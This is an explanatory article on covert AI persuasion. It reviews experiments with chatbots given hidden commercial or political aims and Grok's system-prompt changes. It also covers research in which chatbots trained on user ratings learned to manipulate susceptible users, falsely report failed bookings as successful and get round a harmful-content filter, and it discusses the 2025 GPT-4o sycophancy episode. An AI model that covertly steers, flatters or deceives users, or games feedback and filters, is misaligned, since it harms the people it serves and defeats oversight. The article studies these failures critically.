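# Covert AI persuasion that its targets do not detect

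## What a target of persuasion can fail to notice

Covert AI persuasion occurs when AI-written text influences people who don't know something important about it. They may not know that an AI wrote the text, that someone set up the AI to push in one direction, or that their own opinion has changed. The text can come from a chatbot, a writing assistant, or an ordinary-looking social media account. Covert AI persuasion became a practical concern when large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, could hold long, fluent conversations with millions of people at once.

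In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,035 participants in the US and the UK and let each pick an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", to discuss with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, but many did not know that the researchers had given it a hidden incentive. For the investing question, the incentive was commercial, and the belief at stake was that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial.

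The chatbot's instructions were to make the incentive look like the best choice, briefly acknowledge any alternative before reframing it, and keep the user from realizing that there was an agenda. At each turn the software also drew three tactics at random from a list that included flattery, fear, scarcity and appeals to authority, and the model could use one or none. Other participants got a chatbot with instructions to lay out pros and cons and let the user decide. Participants whose chatbot had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving toward the harmful belief. Yet people in both groups had much the same experience of typing a question about money and getting a friendly, competent answer.

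### Source, aim and change

The investor knows that the advice comes from a machine but doesn't know its aim. They may or may not know that their own view has shifted. In practice, a person can be unaware of the source, the aim or the shift without being unaware of the other two, so these three kinds of ignorance need separate names.

A hidden source means that the target does not know an AI system wrote the message. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, users award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view. Someone who gives a delta to an AI-written comment, as happened in an unauthorized University of Zurich experiment, has noticed the change and announced it publicly, but is mistaken about who or what caused it. A target can also recognize the position a message supports without knowing its source. In the experiment behind *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model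 Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot openly argued for a pro-immigration policy with all participants, but presented itself to some as a human and to others as an AI.

An aim is hidden when the target does not know that the system was built, instructed or paid to push in one direction, or that it leans that way. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, gave readers a choice of ebooks after randomly designating a fifth of the catalog as sponsored. When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. When a chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. Those shoppers knew they were using a chatbot, but fewer than one in four reported noticing any bias.

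A target of persuasion may not notice that their opinion or choice has changed. Writing assistants are a likely source of such changes. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which a slanted writing assistant changed both the opinions in users' text and the attitudes they held afterwards. Users in that position know that software is suggesting words, but they may still think they held the resulting opinion all along.

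People can still be persuaded when they know the source and aim of the influence, though knowing sometimes weakens the effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on using AI dialogue to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, the effect was not detectably weaker among participants who were told outright that the AI would try to persuade them. But in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people who saw a chatbot's instructions word for word before a political conversation were persuaded less.

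### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them. The term is neutral and applies to a swindler as much as to a doctor who talks a patient into a vaccination. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in a similarly broad way and divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgement by using cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making.

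Real conversations mix rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes "hidden influence" as the most influential definition in the field, but warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness. The target of a guilt trip, for example, may see exactly what is going on and give in anyway, and many people would still call that manipulation.

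An accurate argument from a hidden source is harder to classify. Suppose an AI system writes a comment about vaccines and posts it under a human name. Every claim is true and the reasoning is sound. This looks like rational persuasion by the standard of El-Sayed and colleagues, because the reader received good reasons and was free to check them. The argument would be no better or worse if a person had written it.

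One objection is that the human name is itself false information that readers use. Opening a comment with "as a nurse" invites a kind of trust that no machine has earned. Another objection is that true facts can be presented selectively. Everything a chatbot says about a fund it is selling can be true. The customer can evaluate each fact, but has no reason to look for missing ones without knowing that someone chose which to mention. El-Sayed and colleagues themselves acknowledge that rational persuasion can do harm when a person lacks important information. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user, whether or not the argument is accurate.

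Covert persuasion seems easier to defend on the grounds that its arguments are accurate when it hides only its source than when it hides its aim. Readers can still check the claims if they are mistaken about who wrote them, but they won't know what to check for if they misjudge the aim.

In *Just the Facts*, an AI that was free to offer relevant facts and counterarguments, but was not told to persuade, reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much as the standard persuasive version did. The effect dropped sharply only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Conspiracy theories may be unusual in how much factual rebuttal they invite. But if the pattern holds more widely, a definition of manipulation that exempts accurate argument will exempt much of the AI persuasion that works.

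### How a chatbot comes to lean

The operator of a chatbot (the company or person who offers it to the public) can steer it most easily through the system prompt. This is a block of instructions in ordinary language that the model processes before the user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see. Shen and colleagues used only system prompts of about a page to make the same model, GPT-4o, act as either a covert salesman or a neutral adviser.

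In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found a line in its system prompt instructing it to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that the company removed the line and blamed an employee who had acted without approval. Users could find the line because xAI lets people inspect these prompts, so this case is better documented than most.

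The instruction also did not work well. *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?* (Jones, 2025) describes an archived conversation from that period in which a user asked who the biggest spreader of disinformation on X was. Grok replied that it lacked the data to say definitively, but still named Musk as a notable contender. After xAI removed the instruction, Grok answered only "Elon Musk".

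Other changes to Grok's prompt varied widely in how noticeable they were. One had obvious effects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that for a few hours in May 2025 the chatbot kept bringing up "white genocide", including in reply to a baseball podcast's question about a shortstop's statistics. xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

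The changes of that summer were harder to see from any one conversation. In July 2025 xAI added an instruction to assume that some media information is biased, and users told Fortune (2025) that the answers had moved to the right. To establish how far, New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under each of its successive system prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarizes the result: by July 11 the updates had moved the answers rightward on more than half of the questions, while a business version without those prompts was much more neutral. A user who asked one question on one day would have had nothing to compare the answer with. (The test shows that the answers changed. It leaves open whether any reader's opinion did.)

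The other main way to steer a model is further training, in which the developer adjusts the model's internal parameters using examples of the answers it wants or ratings of the answers it gets. A user can't find a bias introduced this way by reading the model's prompt, because it isn't written there. Jones cites a Business Insider report, based on internal documents and interviews with employees, that xAI was training Grok to push right-wing beliefs.

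A model can also lean to one side without anyone intending it. Jones notes that earlier studies had found Grok to be left-leaning on subjects such as inequality and diversity. Musk attributed this to the media articles and web pages in its training data. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes a different cause. If training rewards a system for how people respond to it, and the system can easily influence people, then changing the people becomes one way to get the reward. This incentive comes from how the training score works, and no one at the company has to want the result.

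The evidence conflicts on whether a chatbot's unintended lean changes people's opinions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models explicitly told to argue a side had a large effect. Models that simply discussed the issue had no detectable effect in the direction of their own politics, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. But in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, every chatbot condition shifted opinions relative to the control group, including one in which the chatbot had no direction to push. The studies differ in too many ways to settle the question, and some of the shift in the spoken conversations could come simply from discussing the issue.

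Users can no more see an unintended slant than a paid one, so it makes sense to count both as hidden aims. Whether the unintended kind is manipulation depends on the definition. Definitions that require intent exclude it, while El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs by their likely effect on the reader.

### Measuring a change that nobody reports

Researchers who study persuasion commonly ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Someone who goes from 50 to 53 has moved 3 points.

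A change in someone's answers is weak evidence of persuasion, because people answer slightly differently when asked the same question twice, and almost any conversation will make them think. Shen and colleagues report that their participants moved by 15.7 points on average, but that figure counts movement in both directions and includes people who had talked to the neutral chatbot. The median shift was close to zero once direction was taken into account.

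Random assignment deals with this problem. Chance decides who talks to the persuasive chatbot (the treatment group) and who doesn't (the control group). With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, measured or not. If their average opinions then differ by more than chance would explain, the chatbot caused the difference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a large set of experiments on British political issues, defines its persuasive effect as the treatment group's average opinion after the conversation minus the control group's.

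What a study measures depends on its control group. If the control group had no persuasive conversation, the comparison measures the conversation's whole effect, including that of any facts that came up. Using people who talked to a neutral chatbot about the same subject as the control group, which the design of Shen and colleagues allows, comes closer to isolating the effect of the steering.

Points are easy to read but hard to compare across studies. *The AI's Poker Face* used a scale from −5 to 5, on which a shift of one point is a tenth of the whole range. Even on identical scales, 3 points mean more where people mostly agree than where they are scattered from one end to the other. Researchers therefore often divide the shift by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of the normal spread of opinions. If opinions on an issue have a spread of 30 points, a 3-point shift is

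3 ÷ 30 = 0.1 SD.

If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 SD takes a person from the exact middle of the original group to about the 54th percentile. The same 3 points would come to 0.15 SD on an issue with a spread of 20. In *Just the Facts*, the AI that supplied facts without any instruction to persuade lowered belief by 11.62 points, or 0.57 SD, which implies a spread of about 20 points. (This is a before-and-after difference within one group, so it isn't directly comparable to a treatment-minus-control figure.)

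When the outcome is a choice, studies report results in percentage points, which measure shares of people. Salvi and colleagues' gap between 61.2% and 22.4% is 38.8 percentage points, which should not be compared with a 3-point shift on an opinion scale.

An average also doesn't show how many people moved. A 3-point effect could mean that everyone moved by 3 points, or that one person in ten moved by 30 and the rest didn't move. A person who goes from 50 to 53 is unlikely to notice, and probably couldn't set the slider to the same place twice. A person who goes from 50 to 80 is much more likely to notice. Random assignment can reveal an average change that no participant was aware of, but researchers have to ask participants to find out whether they were aware of it. After the conversation, Shen and colleagues asked participants to describe in their own words whether their view had shifted,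 and to rate from 1 to 7 how manipulative their conversational partner had been.

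## Why successful manipulation leaves its target with no complaint

Companies often learn that a product is doing harm because the people it harmed complain. Complaints are a poor way to detect covert persuasion. Suppose a chatbot with a hidden incentive talks someone into putting more of their savings into risky investments. For the company to hear about it from that person, they have to notice that something influenced them, judge the influence wrongful rather than take it for good advice or ordinary salesmanship, and trace it to the chatbot rather than to a friend, the news or their own enthusiasm. They then have to find somewhere to report it and make the effort to do so.

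Before people complain about manipulation, they have to notice the influence, judge it to be wrong and blame someone for it. Influence that works by staying hidden prevents the first step, and the later steps depend on it. Someone who thinks they worked out an investment plan for themselves has nothing to judge, nobody to blame and nothing to report. A more dangerous toaster draws more complaints because people know when they have been burned, but a chatbot that gets better at covert persuasion can do more harm and draw fewer complaints.

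In the sociology of law, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat's *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980–81) divides the path from an injury to a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming means coming to see an experience as an injury. *Social Psychology and the Emergence of Disputes* explains blaming as deciding that some person or organization is responsible and ought to put it right. Claiming means demanding that they put it right. The path starts from what Felstiner and colleagues call an unperceived injurious experience. A worker who has breathed in asbestos and still feels healthy has had one, and so has the investor.

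Surveys can find people who never filed a complaint, but only if those people know they had a grievance. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, made this point about a survey of Americans' grievances, warning that many unperceived injuries have "no hope of being recorded".

A doctor can eventually establish that a worker exposed to asbestos is ill, whatever the worker thinks. It is much less clear who gets to decide that a changed opinion is an injury, especially if the person who holds it is happy with it.

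### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

The argument is strongest if manipulation is hidden by definition. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) defend such a definition in *Online Manipulation*, where manipulating someone means imposing a hidden influence on their decision-making, usually by exploiting a weakness in how they decide.

Susser and colleagues support this with two cases about a person who loves martinis. In the first, the person ought not to drink, and friends parade fine martinis in front of them until they give in. In the second, the person plans an evening of drinking. Other friends, who know the person worries about their weight, post articles online about the calories in alcohol, expecting the person to see them. The person reads the articles and decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues count only the second case as manipulation, although it led to the better decision.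 The person tempted with martinis could see what the friends were doing and take it into account, while the person who read the articles was unaware of the friends' plan and acted as they intended.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. A government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs doesn't explain the psychology that makes them work, so its influence might count as hidden. Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on assumptions that are usually right, and that smokers can easily guess why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden if the usual assumption were false, for example if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the pictures to move people from smoking to drinking. By this test, a chatbot that poses as a neutral adviser while selling a fund is a hidden influence.

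Other philosophers think that manipulation can happen in the open. Robert Noggle's theory, as Susser and colleagues describe it, is that manipulators push someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ideally should be. They can do this openly, as in Noggle's example of Satan tempting Christ in the wilderness. Anne Barnhill points to blatant guilt trips. Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), argues that carelessness distinguishes manipulators. They want an effect and don't care whether their method shows the target any good reason for it.

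Susser and colleagues reply that open cases, such as guilt trips, are coercion if the target can't resist the pressure, and persuasion by bad reasons if the target can resist but doesn't. This seems too quick, because a guilt trip may manipulate its target by presenting bad reasons in an emotionally effective way.

If manipulation is hidden by definition, a target can't complain about it while it is succeeding. Complaints can come only from people who saw through the attempt or found out afterwards, so a complaint count mostly records manipulation that failed or was later exposed. If manipulation can be open, some targets will notice it while it is happening and may complain. The count then includes some successful manipulation, but mainly the clumsy or brazen sort. Even open manipulation can go unreported, because the victim of a guilt trip may conclude that they deserved it. On either view,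 complaints are a poor way to detect a chatbot with a well-hidden aim.

Susser and colleagues accept that it is often very hard to establish whether a particular person has been manipulated, because that requires knowing what the influencer intended and what went on in the target's mind. They recommend examining the practice instead, which an investigator can do without waiting for a victim to come forward. The investigator can ask whether the influencer tried to conceal what they were doing, whether they meant to exploit people's weaknesses, and how closely they tailored the influence to individuals.

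### What people notice about their own minds

Psychologists have run many experiments on how often people fail to notice real influences, which a definition can't establish. Most of these experiments are much older than chatbots.

The best-known example is in Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

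Critics have disputed what this shows about self-knowledge. Smith and Miller, in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), objected that many experiments of this kind expect people to report an effect that researchers can see only by comparing groups. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), suggested that the shoppers may have inspected the stockings from left to right and favored the last pair they looked at. If so, the order of inspection influenced them rather than position itself, and those who denied being swayed by position weren't really wrong about their own reasoning.

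These objections are reasonable, but they do little to help someone talking to a slanted chatbot, who sees only one conversation and has no comparison group either. That person may also understand their own reasoning well. A shopper who picks an ebook because the chatbot made it sound wonderful can truthfully say so. But the shopper doesn't know that someone instructed the chatbot to make that book sound wonderful, and can't discover this by introspection. So a hidden aim can go unnoticed even if Nisbett and Wilson were wrong about how well people know their own minds.

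Whether people notice that their opinion has changed depends largely on whether they remember the old one. In Bem and McConnell's *Testing the Self-Perception Explanation of Dissonance Phenomena* (1970), students wrote essays against a view they had reported earlier. Afterwards they tended to remember their original opinion as matching their new one.

*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) describes a similar result from Goethals and Reckman (1973). High school students gave their opinion on busing pupils to integrate schools by race. They then discussed it in small groups with students who agreed with them and one member who was secretly working for the researchers and argued hard for the other side. Students tended to move toward that person's position. When they tried to recall their original opinion, their answers were closer to what they now thought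 than to what they had first said.

Wolfe and Williams ran two experiments, with 128 and 117 psychology students, on beliefs about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. At the start of the semester, students rated their belief on a nine-point scale, and the researchers invited only those with fairly definite views. Six to eleven weeks later, each student read an article of about 1,900 words, randomly chosen to support or oppose their view. Students then rated their belief again and afterwards, on a separate sheet, tried to repeat the answer they had given at the start of the semester.

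The averages below put believers and disbelievers on one scale, where 1 is the most extreme position and 5 is "unsure".

| Experiment and article | First answer | Answer after reading | First answer as remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, opposed the student's view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| 1, supported the student's view | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| 2, opposed the student's view | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
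| 2, supported the student's view | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read an opposing article moved by 1.79 points (4.02 − 2.23) but remembered moving by only 0.44 points (4.02 − 3.58).

Some of that gap has ordinary causes. Few people can remember a number they circled two months ago, and people selected for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time. The students who read a supporting article show how large these effects are, because they waited as long and were selected the same way. They remembered their first answer as 0.42 points milder than it was. For students who read an opposing article, the error was 1.35 points, so about 0.9 points remain unexplained. By the same subtraction, the opposing article changed beliefs by about 1.4 points. On average, students failed to remember roughly two thirds of the change the article caused. The second experiment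 gives nearly the same figure.

The instructions told students that they would be reading one side of the issue, so the article's aim wasn't hidden. Paying attention didn't seem to help either, since students who remembered more of the article were no better at remembering their own earlier belief.

Wolfe and Williams consider two explanations. Students may have reconstructed their old belief from whatever came to mind most easily, which by then was the article. Or they may have assumed that their beliefs are stable and inferred their old belief from their new one. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

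It is also unclear how far the result extends. The researchers chose spanking partly because they expected childless undergraduates to have no strong views on it, and some students may have made up their first answer on the spot. Someone who has campaigned on abortion for twenty years would probably remember their earlier position. The experiments also provide little evidence about changes that happen within ten minutes, when the earlier opinion is still fresh. The findings apply best to weakly held opinions that shift over weeks or months.

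People can also report changes that didn't happen. Wolfe and Williams discuss older studies in which people read arguments on both sides of a controversy. Participants often said that the reading had made their views more extreme, but ratings taken before and after generally didn't show this. Asking people whether their minds changed can therefore turn up changes that never happened, as well as miss ones that did.

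Formal procedures tend to assume that people understand their own thinking better than they do. *Thinking About Thinking* (2026) describes refugee hearings in which decision-makers expect claimants to account fully for their past reasoning. A complaint form that asks users how a chatbot affected them depends on similar self-knowledge.

### The complaint chain

Multiplying the steps together gives the number of complaints to expect from the people a system has steered:

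complaints = people steered × P(notice) × P(blame the system) × P(report)

P(notice) is the share of steered people who notice the influence. P(blame the system) is the share of those people who think the system did something wrong, which means they must both judge the influence wrong and trace it to the system. P(report) is the share of that second group who then report it. If any of these shares is close to zero, almost none of the people the system steered will complain.

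Take two chatbots that each steer 100,000 people, one of them better at hiding it. The ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues offers plausible noticing rates: 22.3% of shoppers reported bias when the chatbot promoted sponsored books freely, and 14.6% did when its instructions also told it to conceal the promotion. Suppose that 1% of the people who notice go on to blame the system and report it. (This figure is invented, but changing it would change both totals in the same proportion.)

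100,000 × 0.223 × 0.01 = 223 complaints

100,000 × 0.146 × 0.01 = 146 complaints

Both chatbots steered the same number of people, but judged by complaints, the better-hidden one looks about a third safer. A company that tested many versions and kept the one with the fewest complaints could therefore end up with a chatbot that hides its manipulation well, even if nobody there wanted that.

The example assumes that hiding the persuasion doesn't weaken it, but in the experiment 40.7% of shoppers chose a sponsored book with concealment, compared with 61.2% without it. The noticing rates also cover all shoppers, including those who would have chosen the same book anyway. About 11% reported bias even when the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.

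Relative to that neutral version, concealment cut the extra noticing from about 12 percentage points to 4 and the extra sponsored choices from about 34 points to 14. Both fell by roughly 60 to 70%, and the smaller noticing figure is too uncertain to show which fell proportionally more. A complaint count would therefore have ranked these chatbots correctly, because the one that hid its steering better also steered fewer people. The danger in the worked example arises when a developer learns to hide the steering without weakening it.

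Using the formula to estimate how many people were steered from the number of complaints is also risky. Suppose a company receives 100 complaints and assumes that 1% of people who notice the steering report it. If 22.3% of steered people notice, the estimate is about 45,000 people steered. If only 1% notice, it is a million. Having no complaints is compatible with perfect concealment, but it is also what one would expect from a chatbot that steers nobody, so it can't be used as evidence for or against a system.

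People sometimes learn later, from a journalist or a leaked document, that they were manipulated, and they may then complain about something they had been content with for months. Many won't. After Salvi and colleagues told shoppers which books had been sponsored, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about five percentage points in each version where the chatbot had pushed sponsored titles. Taking the dollar was an easy way to reject the choice, though not the same as complaining, and most of those who had kept their book before the disclosure still kept it.

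Third parties can also complain, even if they felt no influence themselves. The users who objected to Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump had read it in the system prompt. A relative might notice that someone has started repeating a chatbot's opinions, or a rival publisher might notice that the chatbot never recommends its books. These complaints depend on access to instructions, records or comparisons, so they can expose a system even when all its targets are satisfied.

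People also complain about systems that haven't steered anyone. If a million people use a neutral chatbot, 11% of them suspect it of bias, and 1% of those report it, the company gets 1,100 complaints. That is roughly five times as many as it would get about the less concealed of the two chatbots that steered 100,000 people.

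## What complaints, ratings and incident reports pick up

Chatbot users give companies feedback through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to each answer and through messages to customer support. Serious cases can also reach a public database of AI incidents, a court or a regulator. Companies rarely publish their support messages, so outsiders can't count how many mention manipulation. Researchers know more about ratings because they have studied what can happen when companies train chatbots on them.

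A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer. People also like answers that flatter or mislead them, so a manipulated user may give the chatbot a good rating instead of complaining.

### How ratings can train a chatbot to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a developer trains a chatbot to earn good ratings from its users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to give more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, then ran another round with it.

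Some simulated users wanted support for something they were tempted to do, such as taking drugs. Others wanted to book a ticket, but the chatbot's booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. A third group asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and a fourth asked political questions. The researchers set up the ratings so that bad answers could score well. For example, users tempted by drugs rated encouragement highly, and users trying to book a ticket gave high ratings when told they had one.

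At the start, the chatbot behaved well in almost every setting. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use and theft, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of harmful choices and agreeing with extreme political opinions. Nobody had told it to do this. Its answers varied a little from one attempt to the next, and the training reinforced the ones users rated highly.

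Most real people probably wouldn't thank a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of users rewarded that kind of answer. The chatbot received some background on each user, which made the 2% sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot and everyone else sound independent. It learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% while giving the others sensible advice. It did this even when the background didn't describe the 2% as gullible.

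Average ratings would hide this. Suppose that the susceptible 2% give a thumbs-up to half of the honest answers and to 90% of the harmful ones (these figures are invented). When the chatbot starts manipulating them, its overall approval rises by

0.02 × (90 − 50) = 0.8 percentage points.

The company would see a slight improvement. Reading conversations at random wouldn't reliably reveal the problem either. If 2% of users are susceptible, the chance that 50 randomly chosen users include none of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

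The remedies Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as three quarters of it, the harmful behavior fell only a little.

The researchers also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but not reliably. In the drug and politics conversations, the filter flagged most of the harmful answers, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that got through. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about tickets, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A traveler who was lied to about a ticket will find out at the airport and complain, but one who decided to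 stay home because of the weather has no reason to.

The manipulative chatbots often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. When only 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference in scores. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did not fix the behavior in the drug conversations, so a developer relying on those tests might have concluded that the examples had worked.

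These experiments had no human users, and the researchers call one of their four setups unrealistic. The results can't show how many real people reward manipulation, or how strongly it would affect them. But they make it plausible that training on ratings will lead a model to find such people if they exist. Results were similar with other models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion in the original model.

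Later studies of people have found similar results. Ratings were higher for conversations that risked disempowering the user and for a chatbot that misled its users.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

About six months after Williams and colleagues published their results, OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the chatbot's model. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and pushed them to act on impulse.

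OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training score, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

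Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good. The results of an A/B test, which compared ratings and usage between a small number of users with the new version and everyone else, also looked good. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy specifically. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. Despite their impressions, OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

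*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained ChatGPT had become fawning. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, one user wrote that the chatbot was calling people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine, and described this as manipulation. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

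This partly contradicts the argument that manipulation produces few complaints. OpenAI's tests and ratings did not catch the flattery, but users objected within days. If they had all enjoyed it and said nothing, the company would have had much less reason to reverse the update so quickly.

ChatGPT's flattery was unusually easy to notice because users remembered how it had talked the week before and could compare answers online. Being told that you are divine is also hard to mistake for ordinary advice. The people who complained may not have been the people it influenced. Someone who finds a compliment ridiculous is likely to post a screenshot, while someone who believes it may press thumbs-up. OpenAI's account doesn't separate these groups or measure whether anyone's beliefs or decisions changed.

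OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good. These changes would make release decisions depend less on users' ratings, which is sensible if the ratings helped cause the problem.

### Incident databases and lawsuits

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI systems so that developers and regulators can look for patterns. Public ones, such as the AI Incident Database, draw heavily on news coverage, so someone usually has to notice an event before it appears there. They therefore tend to record sudden changes, such as when Grok began repeatedly bringing up "white genocide", and miss gradual ones, such as Grok's political shift to the right, unless reporters happen to test for them.

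Legal complaints need even clearer harm and someone willing to pursue the case. The best-known cases about emotional influence involve companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, lists settlements in five wrongful-death cases, a €5 million data protection fine and a 67-page complaint involving the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, all within 14 months.

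In a wrongful-death case, the chatbot's user can't complain, so someone else brings the case. The death also gives lawyers and relatives a reason to read the conversations, which nobody would have if the user's views on immigration had only moved by three points.

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort someone's behavior substantially, or has that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

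*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the EU's ban on subliminal, manipulative and deceptive AI techniques. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to see and sounds too quiet to hear consciously. A conversation that a person can read in full doesn't fit that description well, so a case about a chatbot with a hidden aim would more naturally rest on manipulation or deception.

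In its guidelines, the Commission points out that EU courts, interpreting consumer law, have found that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. That would matter for a chatbot that sells a fund by saying only true things about it. The ban can also apply when no human intended the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate by gaming human feedback, much as the chatbots of Williams and colleagues did. A company is less likely to have broken the ban if the manipulation was incidental and it had taken suitable precautions.

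Regulators normally consider the effect on an average member of the group a system targets. That would be a poor test for a chatbot that treats 98% of its users well. The Commission allows authorities to consider the effect on specific people instead when manipulation is closely tailored to individuals.

The requirement of significant harm rules out many other cases. An investor who loses their savings after advice from a chatbot with a hidden commercial purpose might have a good claim, but a shopper who buys a slightly worse ebook almost certainly doesn't. Political persuasion is harder to classify. The Commission says that impairing someone's decision-making can include impairing how they form opinions, but the distorted behavior must still be likely to cause significant harm, and it is unclear how an authority would show that for one person's vote. The Commission also wants authorities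 to interpret the ban narrowly, because breaking it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Who could start a case

These conditions do not require the target to have noticed the influence. An authority can judge a technique's likely effect from scientific evidence and information about how the system affects people in real life, so a randomized experiment could support a case even if no user had complained.

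Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, any person or organization with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, even if the breach didn't harm them. A competitor, academic or consumer group that had tested a chatbot could therefore bring evidence of hidden promotion. Authorities can also open an investigation without a complaint.

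Some complaints go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises certain AI systems directly. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, these are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. People who use the Office's complaints form must identify themselves, describe the incident and name the country where it happened, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Someone with only a general suspicion that a chatbot slants its advice may struggle to describe an incident.

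Employees have a better chance of exposing a hidden aim, because they may have seen the instructions or the training data. The AI Office runs a whistleblower service that lets engineers, contractors and other insiders report anonymously. These reports can expose manipulation that its targets don't notice, but only if an insider knows about it and objects. If training on ratings produced the behavior by accident, there may be no such insider.

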